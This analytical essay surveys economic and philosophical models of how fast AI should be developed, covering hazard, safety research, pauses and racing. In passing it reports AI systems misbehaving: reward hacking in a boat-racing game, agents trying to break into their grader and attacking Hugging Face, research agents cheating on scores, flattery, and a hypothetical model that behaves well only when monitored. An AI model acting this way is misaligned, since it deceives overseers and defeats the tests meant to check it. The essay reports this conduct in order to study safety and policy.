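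Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total on average, as much as ten million years of delay would lose:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

This depends on humanity becoming extremely safe. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity will last 1,000 years on average, and one percentage point is worth only ten years of delay. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection. According to an online summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he finds that the case for reducing extinction risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

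Bostrom's argument can hold even if there is a lot of doubt on this point. If humanity has a 1% chance of becoming safe enough to last a billion years, its expected future is still at least ten million years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 100,000 years of delay. But the conclusion then depends on a small chance of an enormous future, and many people are reluctant to base policy on that.

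### Can faster progress make humanity safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that if humanity has a long future only because today's dangers are temporary, it might be safest to get through them quickly. Aschenbrenner put it more bluntly in earlier work, quoted in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

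Whether they are right depends on the distinction between state and step hazard, which Bostrom drew in his 2014 book. A hazard is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, nuclear weapons add some danger every year they exist. Step hazard comes from each advance to a higher level, such as training a more capable AI whose behaviour nobody can predict.

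In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) explains how a slower pace affects state hazard, the danger that existing systems pose over time, and step hazard, the danger that comes with each new advance. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause prevents step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from existing systems continues.

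Suppose developers could reach the next level of AI in a year. Existing systems have a state hazard of 0.5% a month, or 0.06 over the year, and the advance itself has a step hazard of 0.2. Hazards add up, and a total of *H* means the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Here the total is 0.26, so the probability is 23%. If the developers take two years and learn nothing useful in the extra time, the probability rises to 27%. If they learn enough to halve the step hazard, it falls to 20%.

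Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider state hazard alone. The total danger is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up across all levels. Moving through every level twice as fast halves the total. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will come eventually at any speed, so going faster does no harm. Stopping doesn't help, because the hazard at the current level would continue indefinitely. As an example, they imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again.

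A reader of the forum post suspected that this argument would fail if the danger ahead was high enough. In the simple model it doesn't, since humanity must either get through the dangerous period or remain in danger forever. But if the world could stop at a level where the risk was one in 10,000 a year, it would last 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer that to going through the dangerous period.

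Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety. As a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose. Jones's more cautious planner stops early for the same reason. So even if every new technology is dangerous, the hazard can rise for a time and then fall as people spend more on protection.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's original model, wondered why so many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually consider the next 20 to 100. This difference in timescale is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI. At 2% growth, incomes take 35 years to double, but companies now release new frontier models every few months. AI itself might make people rich more quickly, though the most dangerous advances could still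 come first.

The case for speed is also much weaker when the hazard comes from the advances themselves. Going faster doesn't change the total hazard if each advance is equally dangerous at any pace, and raises it if rushing makes each advance more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power. With a power of 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as hazardous but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so the total hazard doubles. In their model, speed reduces the total only if the power is below 1, although good safety policy can raise that limit.

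Their results can also fail if some protections don't speed up with technology. In one of their examples, the danger grows with technology while protections improve at a fixed rate each year, and a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. AI probably has this problem to some extent, since new laws and security fixes already lag behind the models. Finally, the argument from wealth assumes that governments choose safety policies sensibly, or eventually will.

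A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. It need not be the highest possible rate, as the economists explain in a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), a business essay. Faster growth lowers state hazard, but it also raises step hazard if danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of experiments. The safest rate then balances the two.

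This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a poor one against pacing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up every technology together, whereas pacing would slow only AI while vaccines and other protections kept improving. They support targeted safety measures that do little damage to overall progress, and they deny that their work gives people like Andreessen a reason to oppose strict rules.

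### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder combined both kinds of hazard in a simple model in 2021. Each year without superintelligence, humanity faces a background risk of extinction from threats such as nuclear war and engineered viruses. A successful superintelligence would end that risk, but launching one could cause extinction. The trade-off is nearly the same as in Bostrom's 2026 paper, with humanity's risk of extinction in place of a person's risk of death.

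If the background risk is *λ* a year and safety research lowers the launch risk at rate *k*, the time to launch is when the launch risk reaches:

*λ* / (*λ* + *k*)

The table applies this rule and Bostrom's to a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. For natural disasters, it uses an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that the extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. The last row treats the yearly loss in "Astronomical Waste" as if it were a background risk.

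| What a year's delay costs | Share lost each year | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people (Bostrom's 2026 model) | 1 in 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| Extinction risk of 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 17 years |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Extinction risk from natural disasters only | 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 102 years |
| A year of a billion-year future | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001% | 169 years |

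The ten million years in "Astronomical Waste" is therefore the delay that a given reduction in risk would justify, not a recommended wait. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, very little risk is soon left, so even someone who gives full weight to a billion-year future would launch after 169 years, or sooner if research stopped making progress.

Binder also noticed that safety research can backfire. A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and it may fear losing a nuclear war much more than it fears extinction. If it puts the chance of losing such a war at 1% a year, it will launch an AI system with any extinction risk below 8.7%. It would leave a system with a 12% risk unused, but if someone publishes a technique that halves the risk, it will launch the system at 6%, although humanity might have done better to wait until the risk was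 under 1%.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

In 2024, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, asked whether bringing progress forward by a year would also bring forward the end of humanity.

Suppose that this year is worth 1 unit and that a year at the height of civilisation will be worth 100. Jumping ahead by a year loses this year's unit. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun has become too hot, people get an extra year at the height of civilisation and gain 99 units overall. But if humanity will end because of some technology it invents, the jump also brings that invention a year closer, so people get no extra year and lose 1 unit overall.

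Ord argues that we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether general progress is good for the long-term future. He would prefer people to think about which kinds of progress should come first.

His argument also affects Bostrom's estimate that a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, which assumes a fixed end date. If delaying progress also postpones the end, the long-term future loses nothing. Even a very small gain in safety would then justify a delay, although people now alive would still lose out.

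One reply, based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, is that speed can affect whether a catastrophe happens as well as when. If most of the danger is state hazard, moving faster leaves less time for things to go wrong. If it is step hazard, moving faster only brings the same catastrophes sooner, which is the case that worries Ord. The size of each kind of hazard is unknown for AI, so neither side can settle the matter by argument alone.

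### Would AI successors carry on what matters?

All the calculations so far treat a catastrophe from AI as the end of everything valuable. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, thinks this is a mistake. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that replaced people could build one and spread through the galaxy, and their lives might have as much value as ours. Barnett argues that anyone who counts all well-being equally can't assume that such a future would be worthless, and that the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

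Unlike the founders of e/acc, who are indifferent to human extinction, Barnett thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But if the distant future is no longer decisive, the interests of people alive now matter most, and many of them need better medicine soon. He thinks they should want to speed AI up if they consider the chance of extinction fairly low, such as below 15%, and to delay it if they put the chance above about 50%.

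Critics reply that AIs may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them might contain no well-being. They add that even conscious AIs might not care about the things that make a life good. One reader readily admitted that he values human civilisation for its own sake. Barnett answers that AIs could also turn out to care more than people do about the well-being of others.

Barnett's argument cancels Bostrom's only if a future run by AIs is almost exactly as valuable as one run by people. If the AI future is worth 90% as much, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth a million years of delay. For that to fall to ten years, the two futures would have to be equal in value to within one part in a million. Barnett could respond that the AI future might equally be the better one, which would turn the argument in favour of speed. But if we don't know which is better,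 we have a reason to find out before choosing, because people who wait can still hand the world over to AIs later but can't reverse their own extinction.

### The pace each model implies

| Model | Who counts | What the result depends on | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, log utility | A constant population | 10% growth, 1% extinction risk a year, no limit to the value of wealth | Fast for 40 years, then stop |
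| Jones, *γ* of 2 or 3 | A constant population | The same growth and risk, but wealth soon loses its value | Fast for two to five years, then stop |
| Jones, with half the deaths | Present and future people, with discounting | *γ* of 2 or 3, and a choice between now and never | Adopt at once if the risk is below about 27% to 30% |
| Jones, safety spending | Existing people only | Money can remove up to half of a 1% risk | No set pace, but 15.8% of GDP a year for safety |
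| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity | Limited value of wealth, and possible extinction long after a takeover | Large safety spending first, and perhaps no launch |
| "Astronomical Waste" | All possible people | A usable future of a billion years | Slow for as long as delay still buys safety |
| Binder | Humanity's survival | Background risk of 0.1% a year, launch risk of 50% falling by 10% a year | Launch after 38 years |
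| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state hazard | Humanity's survival | All technologies speed up together | As fast as possible |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, step hazard | Humanity's survival | How much rushing adds to the danger of each advance | Slower if rushing adds a lot, otherwise pace matters little |
| Ord | All possible people | Whether the end of humanity moves with progress | No long-term gain from speed if it does |
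| Barnett | All conscious beings | AI successors are about as valuable as people | Fast if existing people consider the risk low |

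## Does a slower pace make AI safer?

Most estimates of how long to delay AI assume that safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. That rate is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk from AI. If the rate is much lower, there may be no reason to wait.

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind people fear, so safety researchers have to judge precautions by substitutes such as test scores and near misses. Car engineers can measure the effect of seat belts directly, by comparing deaths per kilometre with and without them. A new AI training method may halve the rate at which a model lies in tests, but nobody knows whether that halves the chance of disaster or hardly changes it.

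### Was there anything to study in 2023?

Amodei believes that safety research has become vastly more productive. He says that studying the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria, which implies that the productivity of this research was once close to zero. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight, because researchers can watch them deceive, cheat and break into computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spend it on alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

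If he is right, AI's slow decades did very little to make it safer, and people who regret the delay could fairly say that the world gained almost nothing from it. A world that got ChatGPT in 2015 would have faced the same dangers seven years earlier, but it would also have had capable models to study that much sooner.

Some of Amodei's early work counts against the strongest version of his claim. In 2016 he and several colleagues published a list of safety problems that included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Later that year he helped describe a program that played a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It outscored human players without finishing the race. In 2017 he worked on a method of training systems using people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. The team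 used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

So researchers did learn something from weak systems. But ten years after the boat race, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that was grading them. Researchers had recognised the fault in a toy system long before they knew how to remove it from a capable model, which is roughly what one would expect from Amodei's comparison.

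### Work that takes years anyway

Some safety work depends much less on having good AI models. A mathematical theory of how trained systems come to have goals might take decades, and laws and institutions develop at their own pace. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes this possibility in an economic model of regulation. There, a dangerous technology can become safe as rules and technical protections arrive, but this happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, once the technology has reached a large scale. Limiting its scale then allows time for these safeguards to arrive, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

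On this view, the years before ChatGPT could have been valuable, but governments made little use of them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the proposal barely covered general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators wrote most of the rules for such models after ChatGPT came out. Like safety researchers, legislators find it hard to prepare for systems they have never seen.

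Governments can also prepare without slowing AI development. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that they should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. This is sensible at almost any pace of development, but it works only if governments finish the preparations before they need them.

### Four ways to slow a company down

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed proposals for using the time well. The project, a forecasting group that expects fast progress, suggests four rules the US government could impose.

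| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data and keep making models cheaper to run |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish |
| Older models for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
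| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk, and companies will press them for low figures |

Publication is meant to stop companies passing off ordinary research as safety work, because a company that tried would give its rivals the results of research it had paid for. The nine-month rule slows development most when AI is improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object to it.

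The AI Futures Project would ideally choose the risk limit, because that limit slows companies only when doing so reduces the danger. Minimum shares add most of their extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. The group wants that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. It also admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times that hourly risk.

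### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

A limit on risk does not set a deadline for AI development. If safety research goes badly, a company could wait for years, and rivals abroad might overtake it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, therefore asks under what conditions a government can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline.

He follows AI from the point where it can do all software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and a company uses 50% of it to develop stronger models, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research.

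Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous. At any moment:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*)

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research with the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so putting all of it into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

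The ceiling on the combined hazard from three leading companies is about 5% a month. Under the deadline, no stage of development can arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole process must finish within 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, which would have to be halved nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months, which is within the deadline. If research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

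Even with enough time for safety research, a company also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan proposes doing the safety research first. For a year, the company would put all its computing power into safety and pause capability development. By then it would have four times as much computing power, so it could begin its original development schedule with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety.

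| Policy | Safety productivity, compared with the main scenario | Catastrophe risk | Service value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Same | 75% | None |
| Safety first for a year, all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | Same | 2% | 13% |
| Safety first for 7.5 months, then 39% of computing power for customers | Same | 8% | 4.1% |

Under that policy, customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but the loss is only 13% of the value of five years' services because services at the end of the period are so much more valuable. The plan also depends on computing power doubling every six months, which Gan assumes will continue whatever the rule. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that, so a government might have to buy the chips.

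The hazard ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to. If the companies stayed exactly at it for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. Gan's policies result in a lower chance because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year's delay are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and it offered them "for the sake of example". The project also guessed that a well-run risk limit would cut the 75% to about 40%. To get the 8.3% a month, Gan treats that cut as the effect of a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. Because his scenario assumes that a year's delay would make AI much safer, it can't be evidence for that claim.

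The result depends heavily on the guess about how much hazard research removes. Removing 8.3% a month compounds to 64% a year, compared with 10% in the example used for Bostrom's model. If a year of research removed only 10% of the later hazard, the same one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to about 72%.

### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can add state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a version of the minimum shares that delays the final stage by a year would then raise the risk by 5 percentage points. Restricting AI research to models that lag by 21 months would raise it by 17 points. That rule adds most of its extra time near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

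An early pause would still lower the risk by about 5 points, because computing power accumulates during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. This holds only if the faster pace adds no danger of its own. Many people fear it would, because an overhang of unused computing power would let capability jump too quickly for anyone to control.

Gan's model also helps test the idea that extra time is more useful once models are better. He considers a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research. In the main scenario, the pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because early knowledge protects every later model. Pausing at the start remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is better only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If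 half of it is lost along the way and research becomes three times as productive, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Amodei's case for waiting until now therefore holds only if today's models are more instructive and most of what researchers could have learned from earlier ones would be useless today, as the comparison with bacteria suggests. A plan to slow down later may also never be carried out. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could change its mind, or recognise the right moment only after it had passed.

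Companies can also do more safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, would cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose 11.5% of their services during the period. These figures rest on the same guesses, but they show that some of the safety benefits that people hope to get from a slower pace may be available at the present one.

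Companies don't always keep such promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and the departing co-leader said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, the same number of months could produce much more progress on safety. The best evidence that they can is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In it, AI agents tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose training methods and test them.

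The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

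The comparison overstates the agents' lead. They could test and improve their ideas, but the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of the margin was luck. All ten winning methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions, by up to 12 percentage points, though the study's check was too coarse to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

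Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, so the agents could see whether they were succeeding. The faults that worry people most may have no test yet. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would last through much further training. Closing 85% of a gap on deception tests does not mean removing 85% of the risk from deceptive AI, so even this study doesn't measure safety productivity in the units Gan's model requires.

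Another experiment came closer to the real problem of having today's AI help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace.

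The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a winning method. Agents that tried to hide their cheating might be harder to catch, and people would then rely on flawed safety research without knowing it.

Automating research doesn't clearly favour a faster or a slower pace. Better models can do better safety research, which is a reason to want them soon. But they also speed up capability research, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind. Their agents got a result from each half-hour training run, while the worst faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. Researchers can run many tests for such faults in parallel, but each takes days, and if a new model arrives every month or two, they may not finish studying one before the next replaces it.

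### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Another reason for delay is to find out how dangerous a technology is before everyone depends on it. Economists disagree about whether delay would achieve this, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and that firms may be unable to abandon the technology once they adopt it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as the evidence becomes more reassuring. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because each year society has more to lose from relying on something that turns out to be dangerous. Firms left to themselves adopt too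 quickly because other people bear part of the harm.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people discover the harms by using the technology. In that case, waiting delays the benefits, and people learn nothing about the harms in the meantime. Faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and it is especially attractive if people can undo it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to study in a laboratory.

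A small example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing a benefit of 1 a year for ten years. Otherwise it does permanent damage of *L* and brings no benefit. Adopting it immediately is worth 8 − 0.2*L* on average. If a year's wait would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, so waiting is better if *L* is above 4. If only use can reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is never best, and society should adopt the technology immediately if *L* is below 40 and never if it is above.

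Superintelligence might belong to that last case, where the danger appears only in use and can't be undone. One solution is to run a trial small enough that any harm would be survivable. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator either release a system immediately or first restrict it to a trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

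Whether a slower pace makes frontier AI safer depends on trials that are both secure and informative, and recent ones have fallen short. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, so it learned something from the incidents that it had not learned from its planned tests.

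*Technology Speed Limits* combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down, and it may know more about the danger than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator can best protect itself against its own ignorance with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that it revises as evidence arrives. The company is generally too eager to scale up because it gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. If it still chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a reason that society would share, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to go faster.

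They do not say what the speed limit should be, but they judge the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful models had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The attack did little damage, so their verdict on 2023 may still be right, but it showed that learning by doing can include learning from unplanned failures.

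Gans's argument is mainly about adoption. Schools and employers can learn how today's chatbots affect them without anyone building a stronger model, so a government could accept his whole argument and still slow the development of more capable models. His reasoning supports developing those models faster only where their harms can't be studied in current models and people could recover from them.

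### Do technologies become safe through use?

Supporters of speed often say that people make technology safe by using it, and aviation is a good example. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin to imitate flights, until the metal tore after the equivalent of about 3,000. The manufacturer's test section had lasted more than 16,000 cycles, but engineers had earlier put it under extra pressure, which accidentally strengthened it. Only real flights revealed the mistake, and engineers throughout the industry learned from it. Flying is now many times safer than it was then.

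They learned quickly from use because the failures were sudden and obvious, and airlines could ground the remaining planes. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had neither advantage. Chemists developed them as a refrigerant in 1928 to replace gases that poisoned people or caught fire. After forty years of use, CFCs looked extremely safe, and in 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had detected them throughout the atmosphere, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift upwards, break apart in sunlight and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs two years later, but scientists don't expect the hole to close fully until the 2060s.

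Some of AI's faults, like the Comet's, show up in use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it within three days. But a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being monitored would build up a reassuring record, as CFCs did, until it had a chance to act differently. More years of ordinary use or waiting wouldn't necessarily expose the fault. Someone would have to look for it, as Molina and Rowland did, and find it in time to act.

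## Would restraint by some developers slow the field?

A slowdown can make AI safer only if it gives the world more time, and restraint by a few companies may not do that. Their rivals can carry on and reach the same capabilities at almost the same time. Computing power and know-how can build up during a pause and let progress jump when the pause ends. Customers, investors and researchers can also move to less careful developers, leaving those developers in the lead and the field advancing as fast as before.

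### Why companies race towards something they fear

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

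A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, these effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and capabilities range from 0 to *μ*. When *e* and *μ* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five choose 1/5. The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set to 1.

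| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is generally more likely with more teams or more enmity between them. It is least likely when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. When they know every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a team with a rival close behind takes few precautions. More teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 6, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take few precautions in that case, and the most capable of five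 teams is rarely weak.

The model has no dates, so it shows how competition affects care but not how restraint affects the pace. It does suggest that one team's withdrawal does little to reduce the risk. If one of five teams drops out in the case with no information and full enmity, the risk falls from 80% to 75%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

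A simple example shows how staying in the race can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Even the winner has an expected loss of 12. But if four other firms will build AGI anyway, a firm that drops out still faces an expected loss of 20 and gives up a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 1.6 after accounting for the risk. It should drop out only if doing so lowers the risk by more than 1.6 percentage points. A firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would drop out for a much smaller reduction in risk.

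In an account of the research from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the economists say that a firm can make its rivals slow down too if it commits to a slower, safer approach and they believe the commitment. That is the best theoretical reason to think one company's restraint could spread. The economists also find that limiting computing power can make AGI less safe when there are few firms, because firms spend some of any extra resources on safety.

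Both models assume that precautions slow development, which is usually but not always true. OpenAI, for example, lost eleven days of training in September because its security failed.

### How far ahead is the leader?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation.

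Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much copying those figures imply. He assumes that a follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap and so slows as the gap shrinks. A six-month lead then takes a year to close only if copying supplied about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stopped. The share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured these shares, but if they are roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China.

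A pause by one country could still leave the world in danger. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader pauses for twelve months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

A partial slowdown can be worse than none. In Gan's scenario, a limit on monthly risk makes the leader safer but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most in the late stages, which lets the follower catch up when both have their most dangerous models.

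Open models also limit how much a few companies could slow the field by holding back, because anyone can download and run them, and nobody can withdraw them once they have been downloaded. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates predate the acceleration of 2026, and at twice the pace, a three-month lag is twice as large a gap in capability. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, so closed companies' true lead is probably longer.

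### Where the money and the people go

AI companies compete for a limited supply of chips, so if one company cancels an order, another will probably buy the chips. Suppose a careful company with a fifth of the field's computing power gives up half of it. If rivals buy all of that half, the field has as much computing power as before, but the careful company's share falls from a fifth to a tenth. If rivals buy 80% of it, the field loses only 2% of its computing power.

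Researchers who worry about safety may start a rival company or leave frontier development. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that everyone could soon die unless progress slowed, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. When people leave frontier development because they think it is too dangerous, those who remain are less worried on average. If they instead set up several rival companies, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that the field will put more of its resources into speed. The objection that a restrained company's work would move elsewhere is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and nobody knows how much work moves.

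### Does a pause only store up progress?

A burst of effort could bring today's level of AI forward by a year but dangerous AI by only half a year, because chip factories and power stations take years to build however impressive AI becomes. For example, if AI would otherwise have reached today's level in 2026 and a dangerous level in 2030, the burst would move those dates to 2025 and mid-2029.

Dangerous AI then arrives half a year sooner, but safety researchers have capable models to study for four and a half years instead of four. They lose a year of work without such models and gain half a year with them, which leaves them no worse off if a year with capable models is worth at least twice as much as a year without. If Amodei is right that early models taught researchers almost nothing, a year with capable models is worth far more than twice as much, and faster progress in the past would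 have made AI safer.

By the same arithmetic, an avoidable delay of three to ten years in reaching today's level of AI would have delayed later cures by only a year and a half to five years, so past slowness would have led to fewer deaths than a simple count suggests. It would also have given safety researchers a year and a half to five years less time with capable models, and so done less for safety.

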